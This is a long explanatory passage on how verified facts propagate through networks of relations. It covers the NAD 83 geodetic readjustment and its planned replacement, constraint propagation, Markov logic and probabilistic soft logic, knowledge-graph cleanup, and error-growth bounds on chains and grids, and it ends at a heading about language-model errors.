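The National Geodetic Survey, the US agency responsible for the network, worked on the North American Datum of 1983 (NAD 83) from July 1974 to July 1986. The planners first had to decide how much to rely on the best measurements. Some geodesists understood the original plan to be hierarchical. Under that plan, the agency would adjust a very accurate traverse across the continent by itself, then fit the first-order networks to it, and then fit the second-order surveys to those. The agency chose a competing plan, which was to adjust all the data at once and give each observation its own weight. Accurate observations would still count for more, but the adjustment could correct any part of the network instead of holding earlier results fixed.

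The adjustment used 1,785,772 observations to estimate 928,735 unknowns, or nearly two observations per unknown. The latitudes and longitudes of 266,436 stations in the United States, Canada, Mexico and Central America made up 532,872 of the unknowns. The rest included scale factors for groups of electronic distance-measuring instruments, since instruments of one type might all read slightly long or short. Least squares assumes that errors are independent, and estimating a shared error as an unknown is one way to handle measurements that break this assumption.

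The US part of the network had 258,982 stations but few anchors. Surveyors had fixed the positions of 612 stations in the 48 adjoining states and Alaska, fewer than one in 400, by the Doppler method, which uses the changing frequency of a satellite's radio signal. Another technique, which compares the arrival of radio waves from distant quasars at different telescopes, supplied accurate position differences among 45 stations. The adjustment treated all of these as weighted observations. In Thagard and Verbeurgt's terms, the satellite positions had priority, as in a discriminating problem, whereas the 1927 adjustment had accepted Meades Ranch outright.

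Before combining the surveys, the agency adjusted each of about 5,000 projects separately, using only enough anchors to remove the datum defect. Conflicts with old control can't affect the residuals of such a *minimum-constraint adjustment*, so a large residual points to a blunder in the survey or in the typing. The agency used these adjustments only to test the relations, and then discarded the coordinates they produced. It repeated the tests on 843 geographic blocks of 300 to 500 stations, which cut across project boundaries, and resolved the last problems during the continental adjustment.

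Old measurements could also be out of date. The surveys covered 150 years, and in that time the ground moved in parts of California, Nevada, Alaska and Hawaii. The agency modeled this motion and replaced the affected observations with estimates of what surveyors would have measured on December 31, 1983.

*Helmert blocking* made the equations manageable. Most stations have measured links only to their neighbors, so an analyst can take one block of the map and write the unknowns of its interior stations in terms of those at its edge. The interior unknowns can then be set aside until the end with no loss of accuracy. The Americans started with 161 blocks for the continental network and combined them, mostly in pairs, until only the points along the Canadian border were left. The Canadians did the same from their side. Each country then solved the combined equations as a check on the other. Because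 the relation between angles and coordinates is not linear, the analysts had to solve linear approximations and repeat the process from the improved positions. Three cycles took more than 940 hours of computer time.

The project cost the agency about $37 million. Less than 10% went to the block adjustment and less than a quarter to new surveys. The largest cost was building the database, which meant finding, typing in and validating the old records. Calculating positions from the known points cost little compared with making sure the relations between points were sound.

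The new coordinates differed from the NAD 27 ones by as much as 100 m, and Schwarz separates the change into two parts. One came from replacing the mathematical figure of the Earth, and it varied smoothly from place to place. The other came from removing the distortions in NAD 27. It could exceed 15 m and was too irregular for any formula to predict, so users needed tables or graphs to convert their maps. A wrong starting height in the leveling loop is easy to repair once found, because a single correction applies to every point, but decades of forcing good surveys to fit inaccurate control points left errors with no such simple pattern. Removing them took a complete readjustment from the original observations.

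### From metal disks to satellites

Satellite positioning soon exposed the limits of NAD 83 as well. The American Surveyor's *National Readjustment of 2007* (2007) recounts that, almost as soon as the readjustment was complete, the new coordinates were clearly not accurate enough to control GPS surveys. In response, the National Geodetic Survey constrained the coordinates of physical marks, such as brass disks, to those of continuously operating satellite receiving stations in the national adjustment it completed on June 30, 2012.

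The datum also has an error that affects every point. Its designers meant its origin to be the Earth's center of mass, but the origin is about 2.24 m away, according to the Wisconsin State Cartographer's Office's *NSRS2022* (2026). The 1.7 million ground observations could not have revealed this error, because angles and distances between stations stay the same if the entire network shifts by two meters. NAD 83 also does not model tectonic plate motion, so its coordinates drift as the ground moves.

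The replacement is a modernized National Spatial Reference System. Each of its four reference frames follows one tectonic plate (North American, Pacific, Caribbean or Mariana), and every coordinate carries the date it represents. The primary control consists of satellites and continuously operating stations, and the old marks are useful only when someone observes them again. The system still uses least squares. The National Geodetic Survey's *New Datums Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describes a class of coordinates that the agency will compute by projecting all observations to a common date, initially the start of 2020, and constraining the adjustment to the permanent stations.

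In late 2026, the replacement is not yet official, although its frames have "2022" in their names. Geoghegan, a regional adviser at the agency, attributes the delay to operational problems, staff retention and other issues, and says the agency moved resources from building tools to assuring data quality. The National Geodetic Survey declared the new frames, height system and state map grids stable enough for users to plan around in *Public testing period ends on specific NSRS Modernization products* (2026). The main supporting tools entered public testing on September 15, 2026, with a warning against operational use, according to NOAA's *Modernizing the National Spatial Reference System*. The agency will stop accepting new survey data for the current system on January 13, 2027.

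NAD 83 stays in force until federal bodies approve its successor. GPS World's *FGCS meets to address the National Spatial Reference System* projects formal adoption and public notice by early 2027, and GPS World's *Plate tectonics and NGS's new NSRS terrestrial reference frames* puts official implementation in the first quarter of that year. This schedule looks tight because the National Geodetic Survey has promised at least six months of testing after releasing the last component. Even if the September tools were the last, testing would run until at least mid-March. A federal subcommittee would then have to vote, and the agency expects the move to its official website to take several more months.

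## How do certain and uncertain rules carry a fact to new conclusions?

A surveyor's relations are measured numbers, so least squares can spread a disagreement over them in fractions of a meter. Many other relations are rules of the form "if A, then B". Some of these rules have no exceptions, and a computer can apply them to a verified fact to reach new conclusions, although the fastest methods sometimes miss conclusions that follow. Other rules are only usually true, so each conclusion needs a number for how much to rely on it. Markov logic and probabilistic soft logic both compute such a number, but they can give different answers from the same rules.

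### Rules without exceptions

Suppose the historian has three claims about the day the bridge opened.

- M: the mayor opened the bridge.
- S: the bridge opened on a Sunday.
- T: the keeper collected tolls that day.

According to a memoir, M implies S, and according to a newspaper, M implies T. S and T cannot both be true, because a by-law banned tolls on Sundays.

*Unit propagation* starts by rewriting each relation as a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. The three lists here are "not M, or S", "not M, or T" and "not S, or not T". When the historian verifies a claim, she crosses out every alternative that contradicts it. If only one alternative is left in a list, it must be true, and she can use it to cross out others. Suppose a dated photograph shows that the bridge opened on a Sunday. She crosses out "not S" in the third list, which leaves "not T". She then crosses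 out "T" in the second list, which leaves "not M". From one fact, she has learned that S is true and that T and M are false. The last step uses "M implies T" backwards, since M cannot be true if T is false.

When a question has more than two possible answers, *arc consistency* deletes the impossible ones. *Consistency in Networks of Relations* (Mackworth, 1977) gives a widely taught algorithm for this, AC-3. An arc is a relation read in one direction. The basic step takes an arc from one unknown to another and deletes every value of the first that is compatible with no value of the second. AC-3 keeps a queue of arcs and repeats this step until the queue is empty. Whenever it deletes a value, it puts the other arcs that lead to that unknown back in the queue, because values elsewhere may have depended on the deleted one.

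Suppose a mill, a bakery and an inn each opened in some year from 1891 to 1894, the mill before the bakery and the bakery before the inn.

| Arc | Years deleted | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| Mill to bakery | 1894 | Mill: 1891, 1892, 1893 |
| Bakery to mill | 1891 | Bakery: 1892, 1893, 1894 |
| Bakery to inn | 1894 | Bakery: 1892, 1893 |
| Inn to bakery | 1891, 1892 | Inn: 1893, 1894 |
| Mill to bakery, again | 1893 | Mill: 1891, 1892 |

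The queue is now empty, and each building has two possible years. If the historian finds a license showing that the inn opened in 1893, AC-3 deletes 1893 for the bakery and 1892 for the mill, and every date is settled. If the license shows 1894 instead, AC-3 deletes nothing more, and three different histories remain possible.

Both methods can stop before finding everything that the relations imply. Suppose the historian has no photograph. The mayor still can't have opened the bridge, because S and T would then both be true, which the third relation rules out. But unit propagation cannot start, since every list still has two alternatives. Arc consistency deletes nothing either, because "M is true" is compatible with "S is true" in the first relation and with "T is true" in the second, and "S is true" is compatible with "T is false" in the third. Both methods examine one relation at each step,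 and the contradiction appears only when all three are combined.

Mackworth also describes a stronger test, *path consistency*, which checks whether a pair of values leaves any possible value for a third unknown. If M and S are both true, M requires T to be true and S requires T to be false, so the test forbids the pair, and M must be false. Path consistency can still miss larger contradictions, such as four unknowns that must all differ but have only three possible values. The general remedy is to assume an answer, propagate it and see whether a contradiction follows. Mackworth proposes alternating propagation with this kind of case analysis. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every true-or-false assumption, so the complete method can take far too long. A quick check can leave a claim open even though the relations determine it, and it can pass a set of relations that has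 no consistent assignment.

### Markov logic

Few interesting rules are free of exceptions, and a large collection of them may contain a contradiction, from which ordinary logic allows us to derive any claim whatever. In *Markov Logic Networks* (2006), Richardson and Domingos soften the rules. They call a complete assignment of true and false to all the claims a *world*. A world that breaks a rule becomes less probable instead of impossible. Each rule *i* has a weight, and the probability of a world *x* is

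$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\, n_i(x)\Big)$$

Here *n*ᵢ(*x*) counts the cases in which the world satisfies rule *i*, because a rule such as "students are not professors" applies separately to every person in the data. *Z* is the sum of the exponentials over all possible worlds, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the rules are compatible and all their weights grow together without limit, the probability of any world that breaks a rule goes to zero, so the rules act as hard constraints.

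Suppose someone has verified A, and the only rule is "A implies B", with a weight of 1.5. A world where B is true satisfies the rule and scores e^1.5, or 4.48, while a world where B is false breaks it and scores e^0, or 1. The probability of B is therefore 4.48/5.48, or 0.82.

Now add the rule "B implies C", also with a weight of 1.5. With A known to be true, four worlds are possible:

| World | "A implies B" | "B implies C" | Score |
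|---|---|---|---|
| B true, C true | Satisfied | Satisfied | 20.09 |
| B true, C false | Satisfied | Broken | 4.48 |
| B false, C true | Broken | Satisfied | 4.48 |
| B false, C false | Broken | Satisfied | 4.48 |

The worlds' scores add up to 33.53. Those where C is true total 24.57, so the probability of C is 24.57/33.53, or 0.73. The worlds where B is true also total 24.57, so the probability of B has fallen from 0.82 to 0.73 without any new evidence about B.

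The probability of B falls because "B implies C" is automatically true in any world where B is false. The second rule gives full credit to both worlds where B is false, but to only one of the two where B is true. The effect grows with the number of such rules. If B had four consequences, each with its own rule of weight 1.5, its probability would be 0.39. A historian who wrote down four consequences of B to test later would make B look improbable before testing any.

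This happens because, as Richardson and Domingos warn, a weight equals the log odds of its rule only "other things being equal", and changing the truth of one rule usually changes others that share its claims. In practice, Richardson and Domingos also give each kind of claim its own weight, which roughly captures how often it is true. A weight of 0.49 on B would bring B's probability back to 0.82 and raise C's to 0.76. A Bayesian network avoids the problem by using conditional probabilities as its parameters, so adding "C given B" leaves B's probability unchanged, but its dependencies cannot form a cycle.

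*Markov Logic Networks* tested its method on the computer science department at the University of Washington, where its authors worked. Four volunteers from the department wrote rules, such as "each student has at most one advisor", which were merged into 96 formulas that were not all compatible. The task was to work out who advised whom from other facts about the department. The method learned the weights from four research areas and was tested on a fifth, with each of the five held out in turn. Each method's score was the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every true pair ranks above every false one. Markov logic with the volunteers' rules scored 0.215. The same rules treated as pure logic, by looking only at worlds that satisfied as many of them as possible, scored 0.059, and two purely statistical methods scored 0.054 and 0.015.

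A score of 0.215 is still low. Richardson and Domingos attribute this partly to the database, which supported only a minority of the advising relationships. They also tried adding rules that a program had learned from the data, and the score fell to 0.152. With a second set, which the program had produced by modifying the volunteers' rules, it fell to 0.011. Learned weights made contradictory human rules useful, but they did not prevent every bad rule from lowering the score.

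### Probabilistic soft logic

*Probabilistic soft logic* (PSL) replaces true and false with values from 0 to 1. Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2015), in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*, define "not A" as 1 − A, "A or B" as the smaller of A + B and 1, and "A and B" as the larger of A + B − 1 and 0. Since "A implies B" means "not A, or B", it is fully satisfied when B is at least as large as A. Otherwise it falls short by an amount called its *distance to satisfaction*:

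$$d = \max\{A - B,\; 0\}$$

This function is called a hinge loss because its graph is flat at zero, then bends and rises in a straight line. PSL multiplies each rule's distance, or the distance squared, by the rule's weight and looks for the values that minimize the total.

Suppose A is verified, so its value is 1, and "A implies B" has a weight of 2. Suppose also that B is the sort of claim that is usually false, so there is a prior for "not B" with a weight of 1. The rule falls short by 1 − B and the prior by B. With squared losses, the total is

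$$2(1-B)^2 + B^2$$

Its rate of change is −4(1 − B) + 2B, which is zero when B = 2/3. Surveyors divide up a misclosure in the same way. The rule has a residual of 1/3 and a weight of 2, and the prior has a residual of 2/3 and a weight of 1, so weight times residual is 2/3 for both.

Without the squares, the total is 2(1 − B) + B, or 2 − B, which is smallest when B = 1. The heavier rule is then fully satisfied, and the answer shows no sign of the conflict. If the two weights were equal, every value of B from 0 to 1 would be equally good. Bach and colleagues let the user choose either form for each rule, and recommend squares where the result should reflect conflicting evidence.

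Adding "B implies C" with a weight of 2 leaves B at 2/3, because C can rise to 2/3 without penalty. B falls only if there is a reason to doubt C. A prior for "not C" with a weight of 1 would reduce B to 0.55 and C to 0.36.

### What the two numbers mean

PSL's 2/3 is the value of B in the most probable assignment, not the probability that B is true. Bach and colleagues allow it to be read as a degree of belief, a confidence, a ranking or a quantity that comes in degrees, such as the similarity of two documents. For the same rules, with A verified, a weight of 2 on "A implies B" and a weight of 1 on "not B", Markov logic gives B a probability of 0.73. Making both weights ten times as large raises that probability to 0.99995, because it depends on the difference between the weights, but PSL still gives 2/3, because its answer depends only on their ratio. A supervisor who wants to accept only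 claims that are 95% likely to be true therefore can't use a PSL value of 0.95 as the cut-off without first checking how often claims that meet it are true.

| | Markov logic | PSL |
|---|---|---|
| Values of a claim | True or false | Any value from 0 to 1 |
| Usual answer | The probability that the claim is true | Its value in the most probable assignment |
| Finding the answer | Sampling many possible worlds | Minimizing one convex function |
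| Source of the weights | People, or examples with known answers | People, or examples with known answers |

PSL takes much less computation than Markov logic. Its total penalty is *convex*, or bowl-shaped, so a method that always moves downhill can't get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest. In Markov logic, finding the most probable world is NP-hard, and computing exact probabilities is harder still. Richardson and Domingos therefore used Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws the truth of one claim given the claims linked to it and counts how often each claim comes out true.

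Bach and colleagues compared PSL and Markov logic on sorting scientific papers by subject. Under the rules, a paper tends to share its subject with the papers it cites and the papers that cite it. Both systems were given the correct subjects of half the papers as anchors. On the Cora collection, with 2,708 papers in seven subjects, the best version of PSL classified 81.8% of the remaining papers correctly and the best version of Markov logic 79.7%. On Citeseer, with 3,312 papers in six subjects, the figures were 72.9% and 71.5%. The systems differed far more in speed, with PSL using squared losses taking 0.70 seconds on Cora and Markov logic taking 184 seconds.

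With many anchors, a rule that is only a tendency can therefore predict most of the remaining answers correctly. But half of the papers were anchors, which is a large share, and more than a quarter of the Citeseer predictions were still wrong.

Both systems can learn their weights from a set of examples with known answers. In Markov logic, training raises a rule's weight if the examples satisfy it more often than the current model predicts, and lowers it if they satisfy it less often. Computing the prediction exactly is too slow, and Richardson and Domingos estimated that even approximating it by sampling would take between 20 and 400 days on their department data. They switched to *pseudo-likelihood*, which scores each claim given the known answers to all the others, and training took 16 minutes. PSL can also use pseudo-likelihood, compare the examples with its single most probable assignment,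 or choose weights that give the correct answers a lower penalty than any alternative, by a margin that grows with how wrong the alternative is.

### Cleaning up a million extracted facts

In *Large-Scale Knowledge Graph Identification using PSL*, Pujara, Miao and colleagues (2013) applied soft rules to the output of NELL, a program that collects facts from web pages and uses the ones it has accepted to find more. A *knowledge graph* stores such facts as a network of points for things, labels for their categories, and arrows for the relations between them. NELL's candidate facts included many errors, such as listing Kyrgyzstan as both a country and a bird, under at least six spellings.

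The researchers combined four kinds of information. The first was about a million candidate labels and 530,000 candidate relations, each with the confidence that NELL's extractors had assigned to it. The second was 300,000 facts that NELL had already accepted, which the system treated as weighted hints because many of them were also wrong. The third was a set of rules for names that might refer to the same thing, weighted by how closely the names matched the same Wikipedia articles. The fourth was NELL's *ontology*, a list of constraints on what can be true together, such as "nothing is both a bird and a country". It included about 87,000 constraints on labels or relations that exclude each other, and the system treated everything in the ontology as a hard constraint.

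A fact about one name can settle a question about another. NELL assigned high confidence to Bishkek being the capital of the Kyrgyz Republic, and its ontology allows only countries to have capitals. Suppose this relation has a value of 0.8, and the match between "Kyrgyz Republic" and "Kyrgyzstan" has a value of 0.9. The label "country" must then be at least 0.8 for the Kyrgyz Republic. PSL's definition of "and" makes it at least 0.8 + 0.9 − 1, or 0.7, for Kyrgyzstan, so "bird" can be no more than 0.3, the sum of the two values' shortfalls from 1. If both values had been 0.5, the lower limit on "country" for Kyrgyzstan would have been zero, and the fact about the capital would not have constrained its label.

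The computation took 12 hours. Earlier researchers had applied Markov logic to similar data, but it required so much computation that they had to limit the analysis to facts within two steps of the ones they were testing. When Pujara and colleagues ranked their results by truth value, 96% of the top 1% were correct, as were 90% of the top 10% and 74% of the top 25%. Another paper by the same team, *Knowledge Graph Identification*, reports better accuracy than existing methods in much less time, on NELL and on a synthetic dataset built from a music database.

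The precision at the top of the ranking is impressive for a system whose inputs included no independently checked facts. It shows how well hard exclusions can work when errors are scattered, as when one extractor called Kyrgyzstan a bird while other extractions fitted a country. The same rules would not help if the extractors had made a coherent mistake, such as giving Kyrgyzstan another country's capital and neighbors. Lower in the ranking, one result in four was wrong even after the system applied all the constraints.

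### Rules and facts from language models

People wrote the rules in these systems, which limited how much the rules could cover. Coppola (2026), in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*, argues that language models remove this limit because they can take over the annotation. In his system, a language model resolves the ambiguities in a sentence, such as which sense of a word is meant. A fixed grammar then turns the sentence into a logical rule, and a probabilistic network draws the conclusions. The grammar is necessary because language models linked only 12.4% of the words correctly when they wrote the exact structure themselves.

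The system gets its weights from the wording of a rule. "Always" becomes 0.99, "usually" 0.9 and "sometimes" 0.5. If several rules support a conclusion, and the *i*-th has weight *w*ᵢ and premises with probability *g*ᵢ, the conclusion has the probability

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - w_i\, g_i)$$

This formula, called *noisy-OR*, treats each rule as a separate chance for the conclusion to be true. If birds usually fly (with probability 0.9) and Tweety is certainly a bird, then Tweety flies with probability 0.9.

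The system passed all 44 of its inference tests, and the grammar correctly translated all 33 test sentences once someone had removed their ambiguity. Both test sets are small, and Coppola describes developing them by running a case, watching it fail and then fixing the grammar or the inference engine, so the perfect scores don't show how well the system would handle new sentences. He also claims that the network cannot hallucinate, because every answer comes with a derivation and it returns 0.5 when there is none. A derivation lets a person inspect each step, but it can rest on a false rule, and the system can't distinguish a well-founded rule from one that a language model made up. The value 0.5 is also ambiguous, because the system returns it both when it has no information and when it applies a "sometimes" rule to a certain premise.

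A language model can also supply the facts, as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) introduced ModelLog, a framework that tests whether these probabilities fit rules written by people. (This Richardson is not the co-author of Markov logic.) For example, a model that accepts "alcohol" as the next word after "When driving, it is not safe to drink" should also accept it after a paraphrase, and should reject it when "not" is missing. ModelLog treats each prediction as a claim that is true with some probability, then adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of true and false claims that satisfy the rules.

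Feeding a language model's confidence into a system of rules requires two corrections. First, a word's raw probability understates how acceptable it is, because many acceptable words share the total. One small model gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055 after "A computer is not an", so ModelLog raises each probability according to how many plausible continuations there are. Second, some rules are easy to satisfy by chance. "A implies B" allows three of the four combinations of true and false, so random guesses satisfy it 75% of the time. ModelLog rescales its score so that chance is 0 and perfect satisfaction is 1, which turns a raw score of 0.80 on that rule into 0.20.

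Even after these corrections, the models did poorly on tests of negation, mutual exclusion and consistency, and larger models broke some of the constraints more often than smaller ones. The study tested pre-trained models that had not yet been trained further to act as assistants, so it does not show how assistants would perform. But it gives a reason not to use a model's stated probabilities directly in logical inference.

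### Who has checked the weights?

In all of these systems, the conclusion depends on weights as well as facts, and often nobody has verified the weights. If "A implies B" has a weight of 1 in Markov logic, a verified A makes B 73% likely. With a weight of 3, B is 95% likely. A critic could fairly object that this difference comes more from a number someone chose than from the archive notice, the one thing the historian checked.

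Anyone who applies rules without stating weights is still choosing them, because a hard rule has an infinite weight and an omitted rule has a weight of zero. The geodesists who held their old arcs fixed had chosen weights without writing them down. In the Washington experiment, treating all the volunteers' rules as equally binding worked much worse than learning a separate weight for each.

The usual answer to the objection is to learn the weights, but this requires many checked answers of the right kind. Richardson and Domingos learned from the records of four research areas at a time and counted anything missing from the database as false. They describe the database as very incomplete, so some of the answers they learned from were probably wrong. Bach and colleagues trained on half of each citation collection. A supervisor with only a few anchors has no comparable set of answers, and weights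 learned on one subject may be wrong for another.

A more modest approach is to base the weight on something a person can check. Richardson and Domingos suggest writing down how often each rule should hold and then computing the weights that reproduce those frequencies. A supervisor can test such a frequency with a sample. If she finds 100 cases in which A is true, and B is true in 82 of them, a single rule needs a weight of about 1.5. Sampling error leaves a plausible range of roughly 1.1 to 2.1, which puts the probability of B between 75% and 89%. If her decision is the same at both ends of the range, she doesn't need a more exact weight. The sample tests the rule as a whole, so it supports every conclusion drawn with that rule, provided the new cases resemble the sampled ones.

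This works less well when rules overlap. Weights add up in Markov logic, so a second copy of "A implies B" with a weight of 1.5 raises the probability of B from 82% to 95%. In noisy-OR, a second "usually" rule likewise raises it from 0.9 to 0.99. A program could remove exact copies, but a language model can easily write one rule in two wordings, or produce two rules that come from the same mistaken belief. The second rule then raises the probability of B without adding evidence. Auditing each rule separately would not catch this, since both would pass. Learning the weights together can correct for the overlap, because the examples show how often B follows when both rules apply.

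## How far from a verified fact do answers stay correct?

A sample of 100 cases can show a supervisor how often one relation holds. Most derived answers depend on several relations in a row, so she also needs to know how quickly errors build up with distance from the verified fact. This rate depends on how many separate routes lead back to that fact and whether the errors along those routes are independent.

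### A single chain

Suppose the historian has a long chain of "agree" and "differ" relations, each independently wrong with probability *p*. As in the bridge example, a second wrong relation undoes the reversal caused by the first, so an answer is right when the number of wrong relations between it and the anchor is even.

Bello and Honorio (2019), in *Exact inference in structured prediction*, use a notation that makes this easy to calculate. They represent each relation by a number that is +1 if the relation is right and −1 if it is wrong, so its average is (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*. The answer at the end of *k* relations is right when their numbers multiply to +1. Because the relations are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, (1 − 2*p*)^*k*. If the answer is right with probability *P*, that average is also *P* − (1 − *P*), and setting the two equal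 gives

$$P = \frac{1 + (1-2p)^k}{2}$$

With *p* at 5%, the chain loses most of its value within 20 steps:

| Relations from the anchor | Answer is right | Every relation is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 80% | 77% |
| 10 | 67% | 60% |
| 20 | 56% | 36% |
| 50 | 50% | 8% |

The two columns differ because a second error sometimes cancels the first. This happens often only when a claim has two possible values. When there are many possible answers, as with the year the bridge opened, errors rarely cancel, so the last column is the better guide.

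If the anchor, here the archive notice, is itself wrong 5% of the time, every answer is as doubtful as if it were one relation further from the anchor. Even with a perfect anchor at one end of a chain of 100 unchecked claims, only 54.5% of the answers would be right on average, which is hardly better than guessing.

Cutting *p* by a factor of ten allows a chain about ten times as long. To keep the last answer at least 90% likely to be right, the chain can have at most 2 relations if *p* is 5%, 11 if it is 1%, and 111 if it is 0.1%.

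### Extra routes between numbers

A surveyor who reaches the same hilltop by two routes can average the two position estimates. *Error Scaling Laws for Linear Optimal Estimation from Relative Measurements* (Barooah and Hespanha, 2009) works out how much this improves accuracy in a network of any shape. Its sensors can measure their positions relative to their neighbors, but not their absolute positions. One sensor is the anchor, and the others get the most accurate positions that weighted least squares can provide.

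We can treat each measurement as an electrical resistor whose resistance equals the variance of the measurement's error, meaning the average squared error. The variance of the error at any point is then the *effective resistance* between that point and the anchor, which is the resistance a meter would show if connected to both.

The rules for simple circuits show why. Along a single path, independent errors add their variances, just as resistors in series add their resistances. If two separate paths give estimates with variances *V*₁ and *V*₂, the best weighted average has a variance *V* that follows the rule for resistors in parallel:

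$$\frac{1}{V} = \frac{1}{V_1} + \frac{1}{V_2}$$

Suppose each leveling measurement has a typical error of 1 cm, so its variance is 1 cm². A path of four measurements has a variance of 4 cm² and a typical error of 2 cm. Two such paths in parallel have a variance of 2 cm² and a typical error of 1.4 cm. If the second path had 12 measurements instead, it would still reduce the variance from 4 cm² to 3 cm². Adding a measurement can never make the best estimate less accurate, because variances combine like resistances, and adding a resistor never raises the resistance between two points.

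However, an added measurement doesn't always make a particular point more accurate. If the surveyor measures between the midpoints of her two equal paths, the far end is no more accurate than before. In the corresponding circuit, both midpoints are at the same voltage, so no current flows between them. The new measurement does improve the midpoints, whose variance falls from 1.5 to 1.17 cm².

In a large network, the growth of the error depends on the network's shape. Barooah and Hespanha call a network dense in two dimensions if someone can draw its points across a plane without leaving ever larger holes, and points that are close on the page are only a few measurements apart. Density in one or three dimensions means the same for a line or for space. The variance grows at most linearly with distance in a network that is dense in one dimension, and at most logarithmically in two. In three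 dimensions it stays below a fixed limit at any distance. For regular lattices these are the actual rates of growth. If each measurement has a variance of 1, the standard formulas for infinite resistor lattices give these variances:

| Steps from the anchor | Chain | Square grid | Cubic lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

A single anchor may therefore be enough for a cubic lattice of any size, while a chain needs new anchors as it grows.

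The number of relations per claim does not determine how fast errors grow with distance from a verified fact. Barooah and Hespanha compare three networks in which every point has six neighbors. Errors grow linearly on a line where each point connects to the nearest three on either side, logarithmically on a triangular grid, and not at all on a cubic lattice. The line's extra connections all run in the same direction, so a distant point still depends on a narrow band of them.

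These results assume that the errors average zero and are uncorrelated. If a stretched staff makes all four of the surveyor's measurements 1 cm too large, her total error is 4 cm instead of about 2. If she levels a second path with the same staff, she may repeat the error instead of averaging it out.

### Extra routes between yes-or-no claims

Yes-or-no claims can't be averaged, but extra relations between them can correct a wrong one. In *Tight Error Bounds for Structured Prediction* (2014), Globerson, Roughgarden and colleagues analyze a network in which each relation indicates whether two claims agree and is wrong with probability *p*. Each claim also has its own evidence, which is wrong with probability *q*. The interesting case is *q* close to one half, where the evidence on any single claim is nearly worthless.

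Their method first searches for the answers that satisfy as many relations as possible, without using the evidence on single claims. Because of the symmetry between true and false, this leaves two opposite candidates. The method then keeps whichever candidate agrees with more of the evidence on single claims.

Weak evidence is enough for the second stage because the evidence on every claim counts toward a single decision. If one candidate is entirely right, the chance of choosing the wrong one is at most $e^{-n(1-2q)^2/2}$, where *n* is the number of claims and *q* is the chance that the evidence on a claim is wrong. With 400 claims and evidence that is right only 60% of the time, this bound is about 0.03%. In *Provable Guarantees for Spectral Structured Prediction*, Zheng and Honorio (2026) quote the bound from Bello and Honorio's work.

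The first stage determines how many answers are wrong, and Globerson and colleagues bound that number using a short argument they call the Flipping Lemma. It applies to any patch of neighboring wrong answers surrounded by right ones. Every relation on the patch's boundary joins a wrong answer to a right one, so the answers break that relation if it is correct and satisfy it if it is faulty. The answers must satisfy at least half of the boundary relations, because otherwise reversing every answer in the patch would satisfy more, and the first stage would have reversed them. At least half of the boundary relations are therefore faulty.

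On a square grid, a claim away from the edge has four relations, so it can be wrong on its own only if at least two of them are faulty. The chance that exactly two are faulty is 6*p*²(1 − *p*)², or 1.4% when *p* is 5% and 0.06% when *p* is 1%. Larger patches of wrong claims are rarer because they have longer boundaries and need more faults. Globerson and colleagues add up all the possible patches and prove that the expected number of wrong answers among *N* claims is of order *p*²*N*, provided *p* is below 1/39.

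No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Suppose the grid is colored like a chessboard and the right answers on all the black squares are revealed. About 3*p*²*N* white claims are still undecided because their four relations split two against two. The only evidence left for each is the weak evidence on the claim itself, which is often wrong.

The same argument explains why a chain fails. A stretch of a chain has only two boundary relations, however long it is, so one fault can reverse hundreds of answers. When the chain is long and the evidence on single claims is nearly worthless, every method gets a constant fraction of the answers wrong in the worst case, even if *p* is tiny.

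Whether answers to yes-or-no claims stay correct depends on how many relations connect each group of claims to the rest. The *expansion* measures this as the smallest ratio, among all groups of up to half the claims, of relations leaving the group to claims in it. Lee, Bello and Honorio (2021) give formulas for it in *On the Fundamental Limits of Exact Inference in Structured Prediction*. For 1,000 claims, the expansion is 0.002 in a chain, 1 in a star (where every other claim has a single relation to a central one), and 500 if every pair of claims has a relation. Lee, Bello and Honorio also prove that the first stage can recover every answer, up to the swap, if the expansion is large enough. With *p* at 5%, an expansion of about 26 gives at least a 99.8% chance of recovering them all.

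Getting every answer right is a much stricter goal than getting most of them right. A star graph has far too little expansion for every answer to be right, but if its center is an anchor, 95% of the other answers will be right.

### Adding a few random links

The first stage of Globerson and colleagues' method is fast on grids and other networks that can be drawn without crossing lines, but finding the best answers in an arbitrary network is NP-hard. Bello and Honorio showed that a slower but still manageable method recovers all the answers in well-connected networks, and that adding a few random relations can make a grid well connected enough. The added relations connect distant parts of the grid, so no large group of claims is joined to the rest by only a few relations.

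Zheng and Honorio use a faster method that works on any network. They put the relations in a square table, with +1 for "agree", −1 for "differ" and 0 for no relation, and compute the table's leading *eigenvector*, which gives each claim a score. Replacing each claim's score with the sum of its neighbors' scores, after flipping the sign of the score for any neighbor it should differ from, multiplies every score by the same number. Claims with positive scores get one answer and claims with negative scores get the other. The method took 0.15 seconds on a network with 131,828 points and 841,372 links.

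Their guarantee depends on the gap between the two largest eigenvalues of the network, which tends to be large when the network has no bottleneck. As the number of claims *n* grows, the chance of recovering any chosen share of the answers approaches 1 if all pairs have relations, or if the network is an expander with enough relations per claim. The same holds for any connected network after adding random relations with probability of order (log *n*)⁶/*n* for each pair. The paper describes these as few extra links, but if the unstated constant were 1, the formula would give a probability above 1 until *n* reached about 24 million. For a few thousand claims, the experiments are more informative than the theorem. On networks of 200 claims with six relations each, the method was about as accurate as the slower one.

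All of these guarantees require the faults to be scattered. Globerson and colleagues let an adversary choose what each faulty relation reports, but the choice of which relations are faulty must be random. A 20-by-20 grid has 400 claims and 760 relations, and 11 faults placed at random will spoil fewer than one answer on average. But only 20 relations connect a 10-by-10 corner block to the rest of the grid. If one bad source supplies 11 consecutive ones and gets them all wrong, reversing the whole block satisfies more relations than the truth does. The method then gets 100 answers wrong, a quarter of the total, because of 1.4% of the relations.

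### Do a language model's errors compound?

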